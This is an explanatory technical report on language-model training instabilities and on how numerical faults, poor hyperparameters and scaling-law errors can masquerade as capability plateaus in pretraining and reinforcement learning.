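Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model had roughly 20 loss spikes during training according to *COPUS* (2026), though *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog et al., 2023) mentions "dozens". After a spike, the engineers went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from about 100 steps earlier and skipped 200 to 500 batches of text, including those the model had processed just before and during the spike.

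*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when the PaLM team trained on those same batches from different checkpoints, the loss did not spike. Bad text alone therefore doesn't explain the spikes, which also depended on the state of the model.

Training was harder for Meta's OPT-175B, which was built to match GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones over two months. Meta published the team's logbook, and Glenn Lockwood's notes on it, *OPT 175B*, put the job's uptime at 51.7% to 58.9%.

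The loss also diverged several times, and the team found they could recover by restarting from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. Early in the run they also lowered the cap on gradient size (gradient clipping) from 1.0 to 0.3. At one point they replaced their optimizer, AdamW, with plain stochastic gradient descent, but the loss soon levelled off and they switched back. A laboratory that had only the simpler optimizer might have mistaken this plateau for the model's limit. OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten language tasks and did worse on three, so the instability seems to have delayed Meta more than it hurt the model.

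### How scores grow until training fails

The attention layers of a language model combine information from different tokens. For each pair of tokens, a layer computes a score

s = q·k/√d

where q (the query) is a vector computed from the current token, k (the key) is one computed from an earlier token, and d is the number of entries in each. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights that add up to one. Two earlier tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 73% and 27%. If training triples the size of both queries and keys, the scores become 18 and 9, and the first token gets 99.99% of the weight.

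In some runs, the largest attention score grows steadily until attention is too concentrated and the gradients spike. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes this sequence. Large scores also make attention very sensitive to small percentage changes. At a score of 1,000, a 1% increase adds 10 to the score and multiplies that token's weight relative to the others by e^10, or about 22,000. A small update can then redirect attention completely, so later layers receive inputs unlike those they trained on.

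The optimizer can also make the updates themselves too large. Adam, of which AdamW is a variant, keeps two running averages for every parameter: m, of its gradient, and v, of its squared gradient. At each step it subtracts

η·m/√v

from the parameter, where η is the learning rate. Dividing by √v keeps the steps similar in size whether a parameter's gradients are usually large or small. But v reflects past gradients, so it lags behind when they suddenly grow.

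Suppose a gradient has fluctuated around zero with a typical size of 1, then jumps to 10 and stays there. Each new gradient typically has a weight of 10% in the average m. If its square has a weight of 0.1% in the average v, then 20 steps after the jump, m is 8.8 but √v is only 1.7. The step is then about five times as large as it will be once both averages have caught up. If the weight in v is instead 5%, which Meta used for OPT-175B, √v is 8.0 after the same 20 steps, and the step is only about 9% too large.

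*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a chemistry model whose loss jumped and never recovered. The developers could not trace the jumps to particular data, and the jumps still occurred when they shuffled the data differently or changed how they split it into tokens. They prevented the jumps by shortening the memory of v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, and moving the normalisation step to the start of each layer.

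A parabola shows why too large a step raises the loss. If the curvature is h and the step size is η, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. The distance halves when ηh is 0.5, but when ηh is 2.5, each step lands on the other side of the minimum and 1.5 times as far away, so the loss keeps growing. Real loss surfaces curve more sharply in some places than in others. In a two-parameter example from *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), the loss rises tenfold within two steps, then the parameters settle in a flatter region where the same step size is stable. Spikes that recover on their own may happen this way, but the same work lists the mechanism in large runs as an open problem.

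Drift in the average output score is another source of trouble. The last layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gradient for each score is that token's predicted probability, with one subtracted if the token came next. These gradients add up to zero, so plain gradient descent does not move the average score. Because some tokens are much more common than others, Adam divides each gradient by a different √v. The updates then no longer cancel, and the average drifts.

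This drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but large runs do much of their arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. If two tokens have scores of 0.2 and 0.9, the second is about twice as likely as the first. If both scores drift up by 300, that ratio should stay the same, but BF16 rounds both 300.2 and 300.9 to 300, which makes the two tokens equally likely.

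Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues tested this by training models with 28 million parameters for far longer than usual, changing only the precision of the last layer. Models with the lowest precision failed first, those with mixed precision failed later, and those with 32-bit precision stayed stable in all five repeats. The output scores grew in the 32-bit runs too, so growth led to failure only when combined with rounding. Three remedies prevented the failure, and all kept the rounding error small: the PaLM developers' penalty on large output scores, subtracting the average after every step, and using a simpler optimizer for the last layer.

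These delayed failures have been called "time-bomb spikes". Two larger models, each with 404 million parameters, had almost the same loss for most of training. Then the model with the higher learning rate stopped improving, and its loss rose and did not recover. Just before the rise, its loss curve would have looked like a plateau.

### Testing for instability in small models

Laboratories had found that settings that worked in small models could become unstable in large ones, which are very expensive to experiment on. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* that attention scores also grow and output scores also drift in small models if the learning rate is high enough. The remedies developed for large models worked equally well in the small ones. In two cases, the researchers could also predict an instability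 before it emerged by measuring how the size of gradients and activations (the numbers passed between layers) changed as models grew, and extending the trend.

A team whose large model underperforms can therefore reproduce the suspected failure in a small one, check whether the same internal quantity is growing in the large one, and then try the fix.

A small change in settings can make training fail. *KiteNorm* (2026) reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model of a standard design had loss spikes at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, and diverged at 0.005. A modified design had no spikes at any of the learning rates tested. In 2022, Meta used a similar test on its training data and dropped parts of a large text collection, partly because they tended to cause gradient spikes in a model of the same size.

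However, small models at high learning rates are imperfect substitutes for larger models under normal settings. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, who relied on them, acknowledge that their findings about spikes may not fully carry over.

### Repairs in recent models

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot trained Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter model of 2025, with Muon, a newer optimizer that improves a model more per training token than AdamW but more often makes attention scores explode. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the largest scores quickly passed 1,000. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a remedy called QK-Clip. After each update, QK-Clip checks the largest score S in each attention head (one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel). If S exceeds 100, it multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √(100/S). For a score of 400, both shrink by half,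 so the same input would now give a score of 100. Moonshot trained the full model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The largest scores stayed at the cap at first and fell well below it after about 30% of training.

QK-Clip deals with only one source of instability. When *Musec* (2026) tested it in a small model at a high learning rate, it improved on plain Muon, but the loss still oscillated throughout training.

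New architectures can introduce instabilities. Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel streams and mix them at every layer using learned matrices. This improves results, but a signal that passes through many matrices can grow or shrink exponentially, as it did with the halved shortcuts in the image networks of 2016. If each of 61 layers amplified the signal by 10%, it would grow 335-fold.

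DeepSeek solved this in *mHC* (2025) by restricting the model to matrices of positive numbers whose rows and columns each add up to one. Products of such matrices have the same property, so amplification cannot build up. For its next large model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek enforced the restriction with 20 rounds of rescaling the rows and columns. Its tests on a 27-billion-parameter model, which *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) reproduces, showed a steadier loss and gradient with the restriction.

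DeepSeek-V4 had loss spikes during training. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of several hundred small subnetworks, called experts. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint stopped the spikes only temporarily. The engineers traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. They capped values inside the experts at 10. After a spike, they also rewound training a short way and temporarily used slightly older weights to choose the experts. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why these measures work.

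Extreme values also contributed to the instability in *InfiX-V1* (2026), as did low precision. Rounding could make two close routing scores identical and send a token to the wrong expert. When the developers introduced a similar cap partway through training, the loss rose briefly and then fell below that of a run without the cap. The instability had therefore been limiting the model's learning as well as causing spikes.

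*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models and unrelated to Kimi K2, gives an unusually detailed record of a troubled run. While training their largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, the engineers rolled back to a checkpoint older than the latest one 40 times. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens, nearly half the number used to train GPT-3.

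Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. When the run resumed from step 199,500, the loss usually spiked again at almost the same place. The run got past that point only after returning to step 196,000. As with PaLM, the same stretch of training didn't cause a spike from a different starting state. But new spikes appeared later, and the run resumed more than 40 times from one checkpoint before another rollback allowed it to continue.

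### Rounding errors that cause no spike

Many developers compute attention with FlashAttention, a fast program that works in BF16. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3. Training looked healthy for the first 25 billion tokens. Then the gradient grew a thousandfold and the loss drifted up, though nothing overflowed and the software gave no error. The loss finished 0.2 higher than in an otherwise identical run with 32-bit attention, which proved that better weights existed.

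To find the fault, the researchers froze the model and recomputed part of the gradient calculation in 32-bit numbers for two of its 24 layers. The loss stayed exactly the same, but the gradient shrank by a factor of more than 100, so almost all of the original gradient had been numerical error.

For each query, the exact gradients of the attention scores add up to zero, but rounding can make their sum nonzero. In one constructed example, the gradients are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0. BF16 rounds the first to 1, so they add up to −3/1024. The next step multiplies each gradient by its key and by 1/8, then adds the products. All four keys have 65,536 as their first coordinate, so the first coordinate of the sum is −24 instead of 0. In the real run, the keys became large only late in training, so the errors did too.

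A known one-line fix for a related rounding error stopped the gradient from exploding. The run then looked stable to the end, but its loss was still 0.01 to 0.02 higher than with 32-bit attention. Restoring the zero sums closed this gap and slowed training by only 4.7%.

Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss improved by only about 0.022 a year before 2026. At that rate, a gap of 0.01 to 0.02 could hide much of a year's progress, although losses from such different models are not strictly comparable. The 0.2 gap in the unrepaired run is roughly equal to the improvement from the first hundredfold increase in compute under the illustrative scaling law with an exponent of 0.05.

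The harm from lower precision can take time to appear. *Apertus* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that was switched to an 8-bit format after about 8 trillion tokens. Training sped up by 26%, and the loss immediately rose by only about 0.01. After another 300 billion tokens, the loss rose much more, and the team undid the change.

Some developers accept a slightly higher loss in return for cheaper training. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) reports a final loss of 2.286 with a 4-bit method and 2.267 with BF16, with almost no difference on other tests. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), a mixed 4-bit and 8-bit method reached 2.361, compared with 2.310 for BF16. The developers know how much the method raised the loss because they trained matched models, but an outsider who saw only the final loss could mistake the increase for slower progress.

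### What laboratories measure

K2-Horizon's engineers and those of its predecessor, *K2-V2* (2025), detected spikes with the formula

z = (loss − median)/(1.4826·MAD)

The median covers the latest 1% of training, and MAD is the typical distance of the loss from that median. A z above 5 counts as a spike. If the loss jumps and stays high, the median reaches the new level after about half the window, and z returns to normal even though the loss is still high. A slow drift may never push z above 5. For this reason, *EnergyCal* (2026) also reports the highest training loss and the final loss on held-out text. *OPEN-1B* (2026) used training loss only to check stability and judged progress by held-out loss.

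| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Spikes and divergence | Slow drift, or a lasting rise once the detector adapts |
| Held-out loss | Lasting damage after a spike | The cause |
| Gradient norm (overall size of the gradient) | Numerical blow-ups such as the one in FlashAttention-3 | Smaller errors in a run that looks stable |
| Largest attention score in each head | Attention that is becoming too concentrated | Faults outside attention |
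| Size of the output scores | A possible time bomb | Whether rounding has begun to do harm |
| Activations in each layer | The layers or experts that produce extreme values | Errors that arise only in computing gradients |
| Difference from a 32-bit calculation | Rounding errors, even in a smooth run | Faults in parts that nobody recomputes |

The gradient norm gives little advance warning of a spike. In K2-Horizon's largest model, it helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps beforehand, when a rise of one standard deviation nearly doubled the odds of one. Meta trained OPT-175B in a 16-bit format that could not hold very small gradients, so the software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor to keep them from vanishing, and reduced the factor when gradients overflowed. This factor gave the team another signal. When the loss diverged, it tended to crash to zero while the activations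 of the last layer spiked, so the team chose restart points where both still looked healthy.

A matched control run can reveal a problem earlier than any alarm. In the FlashAttention-4 experiments, two runs that used a 4-bit format for part of attention separated from their 8-bit controls after about 0.1 billion tokens, before their loss started to rise.

### Which failures could pass for a plateau

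Brief loss spikes are unlikely to cause what looks like a capability plateau. The final version of K2-Horizon's largest model survived 154 of them. *BioMatrix* (2026) compared held-out loss before and after each prominent spike and found no meaningful damage. Longer spikes can be serious. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes some that brought benchmark results close to random guessing, but such a collapse does not look like a plateau either.

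Divergence is obvious to the developer, but outsiders see only the resulting model. *Memory³* (2024) reports restarting training with a lower learning rate after each severe divergence, until this stopped working at about 3.1 trillion tokens. The next stage of training broke down after 120 billion tokens of a planned 4 trillion. Anyone who assumed that such a model had completed its training would underestimate what the method could do.

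Changing the data can also distort the loss curve. K2-Horizon's loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase of pretraining. The engineers then changed the mixture of text and reset the optimizer, and the loss averaged 1.10 over the next 100 steps. After 8 trillion more tokens it was still 0.98. The loss was measured on different text in each phase, so the higher loss on a single chart doesn't show that the second half of training made the model worse.

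Cutting the learning rate to avoid spikes can produce a more convincing false plateau. In the chemistry model, a much lower rate also prevented spikes, but it slowed training and led to a higher final loss. A laboratory that cut the rate this way for each larger model would see smooth loss curves and shrinking gains, much as it would with badly chosen settings.

Silent numerical damage is the hardest to recognise because the run can finish on schedule without setting off an alarm. The damage may also grow with scale, since the numerical faults known as time bombs get worse the longer a model trains. A laboratory that trains each new model on more text could see its gains shrink for this reason alone. More compute would not help, but a matched run at higher precision could expose the fault. For FlashAttention-3, a model with 450 million parameters was large enough to expose it.

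## A scaling law distorted by training settings

Poor training settings can distort a scaling law as well as a single run. Two research groups, one in 2020 and one in 2022, fitted scaling laws to many language models and gave developers conflicting advice on how to use additional compute. The 2020 advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, and helps explain why they were trained on too little text.

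### Two rules for the same budget

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows as about C^0.73, which leaves the number of tokens growing as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for parameters in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the two rules give very different models:

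| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (exponent 0.73) | 29 times as many | 3.5 times as many | Falls to about an eighth |
| 2022 (exponent 0.50) | 10 times as many | 10 times as many | Unchanged |

Hoffmann's group tested their rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over seven points higher than Gopher.

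A laboratory that followed the 2020 rule for splitting compute between parameters and tokens could have mistaken the rule's effect for a limit. Suppose it starts with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, then increases compute a hundredfold, and then a hundredfold again. By the Chinchilla formula, its loss falls from 2.58 to 2.18 and then to 1.99. If it instead scales parameters and tokens equally, its loss falls to 2.13 and then to 1.91, and it reaches 1.99 with about an eighth of the compute needed under the 2020 rule.

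### Why the exponents differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the weight updates changes over a run. The learning rate usually rises from near zero during a short warmup, then falls along a cosine curve until the planned end of training. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for nearly all their runs, with 3,000 steps of warmup and a decay that ended at about 131 billion tokens. Partway through such a run the rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to end at that point, which makes shorter training look less effective than it is.

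This explanation was reasonable. Hoffmann's group had shown that the final loss is lowest when the cosine curve ends at about the same time as training, a finding that *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) later reproduced in theory. But the group had not shown that a mismatched schedule changes the exponent.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). The raw data from 2020 are not public (*Practical Scaling Laws*, 2026), so they rebuilt the experiment with more than 900 training runs, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. They then corrected one thing at a time.

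| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 experiment | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Decay matched to each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer tuned for each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting values are close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's group got before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text processed at each step). Their published 0.73 includes that adjustment. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 with a similar adjustment.

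The largest single correction was to the compute count. The 2020 count left out the last layer, which holds about 4.8 million of the 5.2 million parameters in Porian's smallest model but only 8% of those in the largest. Leaving it out makes small models look far smaller than they are and makes them seem to need far less compute, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

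Warmup had a similar effect. It lasted for 1.6 billion tokens, so at small budgets a model of the ideal size would have finished training before warmup ended, or soon after. Smaller models did better because the same budget let them train on enough tokens to get past warmup. As budgets grew, warmup mattered less and the best-performing size rose toward the ideal, which again made the exponent too high. Porian's group fixed the problem by giving each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

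The batch size, about half a million tokens per step, was also too large for small models, which trained for only a few hundred steps as a result. After tuning, the batch ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest, and the learning rate fell from 0.013 to 0.0024. Small batches give noisy gradients, so runs that used them also needed Adam to average squared gradients over more steps. The chemistry model with sudden loss jumps had needed an average over fewer steps, so no single setting is safe for every run.

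Hoffmann's group was right that the 2020 runs had almost no learning-rate decay. The budgets in question required at most 10 billion tokens, by which point the cosine schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. But adding the decay moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the tuned runs reached 0.50 without any decay. The 2022 rule was better, but the group's explanation for the earlier error was mostly wrong. Warmup is also part of the schedule, so the explanation is partly right if read generously, although the 2022 experiment on schedules varied only the decay.

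How much each cause contributed is still uncertain. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song simulated models from Chinchilla's fitted formula. They got an exponent close to 0.73 just by using the 2020 model sizes and parameter-counting method, without changing warmup.

The 2022 work also contained an error, though a much smaller one. One of its three methods fits a symmetrical parabola to the curve of loss against model size, which is usually lopsided. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this biases the results even on perfect synthetic data. It estimated the cost of the bias for Meta's Llama 3 at 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million.

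Errors like these can also make a healthy model look like it has plateaued. At Porian's smallest budgets, the long warmup and the untuned optimizer each raised the loss by up to 0.5, but at the largest they made little difference. A curve fitted to such runs is too steep, so a larger healthy model would have a higher loss than the curve predicts. In the 2020 setup, undercounting the compute of small models happened to offset the extra steepness almost exactly. The curve of loss against compute nearly matched the one from tuned models, so it didn't reveal that the advice on model size was wrong. Among Porian's setups, only the fully tuned one produced a curve that extrapolated well to a run with about three times the compute of any used in the fit.

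### Progress hidden by a high learning rate

Learning rate decay strongly affects the loss, even if it barely affects the best model size. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain why by comparing the loss to height in a landscape where a river runs gently downhill through a steep valley. At a high learning rate, the model moves downstream quickly but bounces between the valley sides, well above the river. At a low rate, it stays near the river but moves slowly. The measured loss includes the model's height above the river, so much of the progress downstream stays hidden until the rate falls and the model drops toward the river.

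The sketch below shows two runs of equal length. Run H keeps a high learning rate and lowers it only at the end, while run L uses a lower rate throughout.

```
loss
 |  H
 |  L   H
 |      L   H
 |          L   H   H
 |              L       H   H   H
 |                  L   L           H
 |                          L   L   L   L   L
 |                                      H
 |                                          H
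 +--------------------------------+------------
          constant rate in H         rate falls
```

Just before the rate falls, H has been nearly flat for some time and looks worse than L. Someone who stopped the experiment there would choose the wrong settings and might also conclude that the model had stopped learning.

The valley is a conjecture, but it has some support. When Wen's group mixed the weights of two checkpoints from the constant-rate phase, the loss along the line between them dipped and then rose, as it would across a valley, while between two checkpoints from the decay phase it only fell. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), Hägele and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate for most of the run and lowered the rate over the last 20% of steps. The loss dropped sharply, and the final loss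 matched that of the best cosine schedule.

They also warn against the opposite mistake, extrapolating from the end of a cosine schedule. The loss improves quickly there because the learning rate is falling, so extending that part of the curve predicts gains that will not come. If the developer continues training, the learning rate is too low for much more progress, and raising it again makes the loss spike and recover slowly. A laboratory that trained a finished model on more text in this way could wrongly conclude that more data no longer helped.

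Engineers can check whether a run with a flat loss curve is still learning by copying checkpoints from different times, briefly lowering the learning rate on each copy, and comparing the final losses. If the later copies end lower, the main run was still improving. Wen's group found that a decay phase of around 10% of training is enough, so the check takes far less compute than a new run.

### The slowdown early in every run

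A healthy run also slows abruptly near the beginning. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, studied models of 14 million to 472 million parameters, along with two larger open models called OLMo. On log-log axes, each loss curve consists roughly of two straight lines, of which the later one is much flatter. After the bend, the loss at step T is approximately

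L(T) = L_d·(t_d/T)^r

where t_d is the step at which the bend occurs, L_d is the loss there, and r is the rate of improvement afterwards.

| Model | Step of the bend | Loss at the bend | r | Fall in loss when steps double | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.013 | 0.9% | 3.88 |
| 472 million | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.4% | 2.80 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.053 | 3.6% | 2.03 |

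Larger models reach the bend at a lower loss and improve faster after it. Most of their advantage at the bend is already present by step 32.

Mircea's group attribute the slowdown to conflict between tokens. Early in training, an update that improves the model's prediction of one token tends to improve its predictions of others, but later it often makes them worse. If the loss on one token falls by 0.5 and the loss on another rises by 0.4, 89% of the total change cancels out. Around the bend in the loss curve, the cancelled share rose from about 50% to 95%, which cut progress tenfold. The average change per token also shrank, but only by a factor of 1.5. In larger models, more of the parameters are free of this conflict, which may be why those models slow down less.

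Reducing the conflict directly might improve a model without making it larger, but the researchers did not try this. A bend in the first several thousand steps is normal at every size tested, which is useful to know for diagnosis. The timing of the bend depends partly on training settings. It came later in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 1-billion-parameter one, probably because the larger model had a longer warmup.

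### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Porian's group found the best settings by trying many combinations on small models, which is impractical for a model that a laboratory can afford to train only once. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) describes a common solution called μTransfer, which is to tune the settings on a small model and reuse them in a larger one. μTransfer relies on rules called μP, which adjust the initial weights and learning rates to the width of the layers. For some weights, doubling the width halves the learning rate.

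Longer training is harder to allow for. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings for a short run are not the best for a long one, and researchers disagree about the correction. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) divides the learning rate by the cube root of the increase in length, while *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the square root. For a run 64 times as long, the first rule cuts the rate to a quarter and the second to an eighth. Each rule may suit its own training recipe. A laboratory that used the wrong one would set the learning rate further from its best value with each longer run, and its gains would shrink as if the method were reaching a limit.

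Settings tuned on a small run can still be useful for longer ones. In *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026), settings tuned on a model with 38 million active parameters, trained on 1 billion tokens, kept longer runs stable and produced losses competitive with those of standard models.

### Comparing whole loss curves

A laboratory can check whether its settings have carried over by comparing the shapes of the loss curves. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled each curve as

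ℓ(x) = (L(xT) − E)/(L(T) − E)

where T is the length of the run, x is the fraction completed, and E is the estimated irreducible loss. Suppose E is 2.0. A small model with a loss of 3.3 halfway through and 3.0 at the end has a rescaled loss of 1.3 at halfway. So does a larger model that goes from 2.65 to 2.50. When the rescaled curves of different models coincide like this from start to finish, they are said to *collapse*.

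The Chinchilla formula helps explain why this happens. When a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the data term is always about 1.21 times the parameter term. Both terms then shrink in proportion as models grow, so their size cancels out when the loss is rescaled. If the loss within a run followed the same formula, the rescaled loss halfway through training would be about 1.12 for every model.

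The curves would separate if compute were divided poorly between parameters and tokens. For the laboratory that started with 1 billion parameters, the halfway value would rise from 1.13 to 1.19 under the 2020 rule, but only to 1.14 if parameters and tokens grew equally. Comparing whole curves could therefore have revealed a fault that was not visible in the final losses.

Qiu's group tested this on models with about 10 million to 80 million parameters, trained on chess games and small images, and on simpler networks trained on an artificial task. When the learning rate decayed, the rescaled loss curves of different models differed less than the unscaled curves of one model trained with different random seeds. This held for up to the last half of training. Dividing each curve by its run's final loss cancels much of the random variation that affects the whole run.

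They then deliberately introduced faults. In the simpler networks, they replaced μP with one learning rate for all widths. The final losses of the smaller networks barely changed, but the rescaled curves separated clearly. In the chess models, the curves separated when training length grew too quickly with model size. *Abra* (2026) has since found the same collapse in six image generators of different sizes, although their loss curves are noisy.

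Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, applied the idea to language models of 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters at the chip company Cerebras. They got the best match by dividing by the final loss without subtracting E. The curves collapsed when three things were the same for every model: the number of tokens per parameter, the shape of the learning-rate schedule, and a quantity they call the AdamW timescale,

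τ = 1/(ηλT)

Here η is the learning rate, T is the number of steps, and λ is the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The timescale is roughly the fraction of the run over which an old update's influence fades.

The method soon caught a fault in a run with 1.8 billion parameters. The ordinary loss curve rose visibly only after 90% of training, but comparing it with the curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that it had started to drift at around 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. The engineers traced the drift to the code that computed the loss, which produced a numerical error only when the batch was split into pieces of certain sizes. They fixed the error and restarted from before the drift, and the run then followed the smaller model's curve closely.

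A run's final loss is unknown until it finishes, so Bergsma's group estimated it by aligning the run's loss curve from 25% to 50% of training with the smaller model's curve. A fault that began earlier could distort the alignment. The same technique let them pick the best weight decay for two larger models after only 10% to 30% of training.

A training run can depart from the common curve without being faulty. The loss curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not fall onto a common curve, because the models differ in tokens per parameter and in timescale. In Bergsma's longest runs, the larger models drifted from the curve late in training because their loss on the training text improved more than expected, while their loss on held-out text changed as expected. A developer who changes the mixture of text partway through training, as the K2-Horizon engineers did, would need a small reference run with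 the same change.

A collapse also doesn't prove that the settings are good. Bergsma's group call it a sign of efficient training, but Bu and colleagues got a collapse with four different pairs of learning rate and weight decay, only one of which was best. In each case, the settings changed with training length according to the same rule. Their result suggests the method detects settings that scale inconsistently but can miss settings that are equally poor at every size.

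Bu's group also predicted the loss itself by combining the common curve with a scaling law for the final loss. Using models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters, they forecast the entire loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. The average error was 0.16%, compared with 1.06% using Qiu's version of the rescaling and 0.71% using Bergsma's. At a loss of 2.5, 0.5% is about 0.0125, so a loss increase like the 0.01 to 0.02 that remained after the partial repair of FlashAttention-3 could still go unnoticed. If the smaller models had the same fault, the forecast would already include its effect.

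## Reinforcement learning runs that level off

In reinforcement learning, the usual measure of progress is the *pass rate*, the share of attempts at a set of problems that the model gets right. It typically climbs quickly and then levels off. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so some flattening is inevitable, but many runs level off far below that.

One reason runs level off is that the model has less to learn from as training continues. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail,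 every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. For a problem the model solves 99% of the time, this happens in 85% of groups.

A run can also level off because of a fault, and many repairs make the curve look better for a while. A repair suggests that the plateau was a training artifact if it raises the asymptote. If it only gets the model to the same level sooner, the original run would have reached that level eventually, and the ceiling hasn't changed.

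### The ceiling and the speed of the climb

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated the two effects by fitting an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to each run:

R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, R_C is the pass rate at that point, and R_0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote, the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. B and C_mid describe efficiency. B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain. The formula holds for one model and one set of training problems, so a larger model or new problems would need a new curve.

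The team, mostly at Meta, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems that software can grade. Every 100 steps, they measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The first comparisons between designs used up to 4,000 GPU-hours per run, later ones used 16,000, and the longest run used 100,000. The team usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run out of its fits, since the pass rate follows a different pattern during that period.

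The last column below follows from the fitted values.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A | Share of eventual gain made by 8,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 90% |
| Batch of 2,048 attempts instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 37% |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 34% |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 74% |

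If the first two runs started from a pass rate of 0.35, the one with the larger batch would stay behind until about 35,000 GPU-hours and then pull ahead. A laboratory that compared them at 8,000 GPU-hours would choose the smaller batch and might later mistake that run's flattening curve for a limit.

Fits to the early part of a run predicted the rest well. In the 100,000-hour run, a fit to the first 50,000 hours gave an asymptote (A) of 0.645, and the second half stayed close to the fitted curve. For the mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 hours remained accurate through 45,000 hours. Based on three repeats of the standard run, the team treated differences in A of less than 0.02 as noise.

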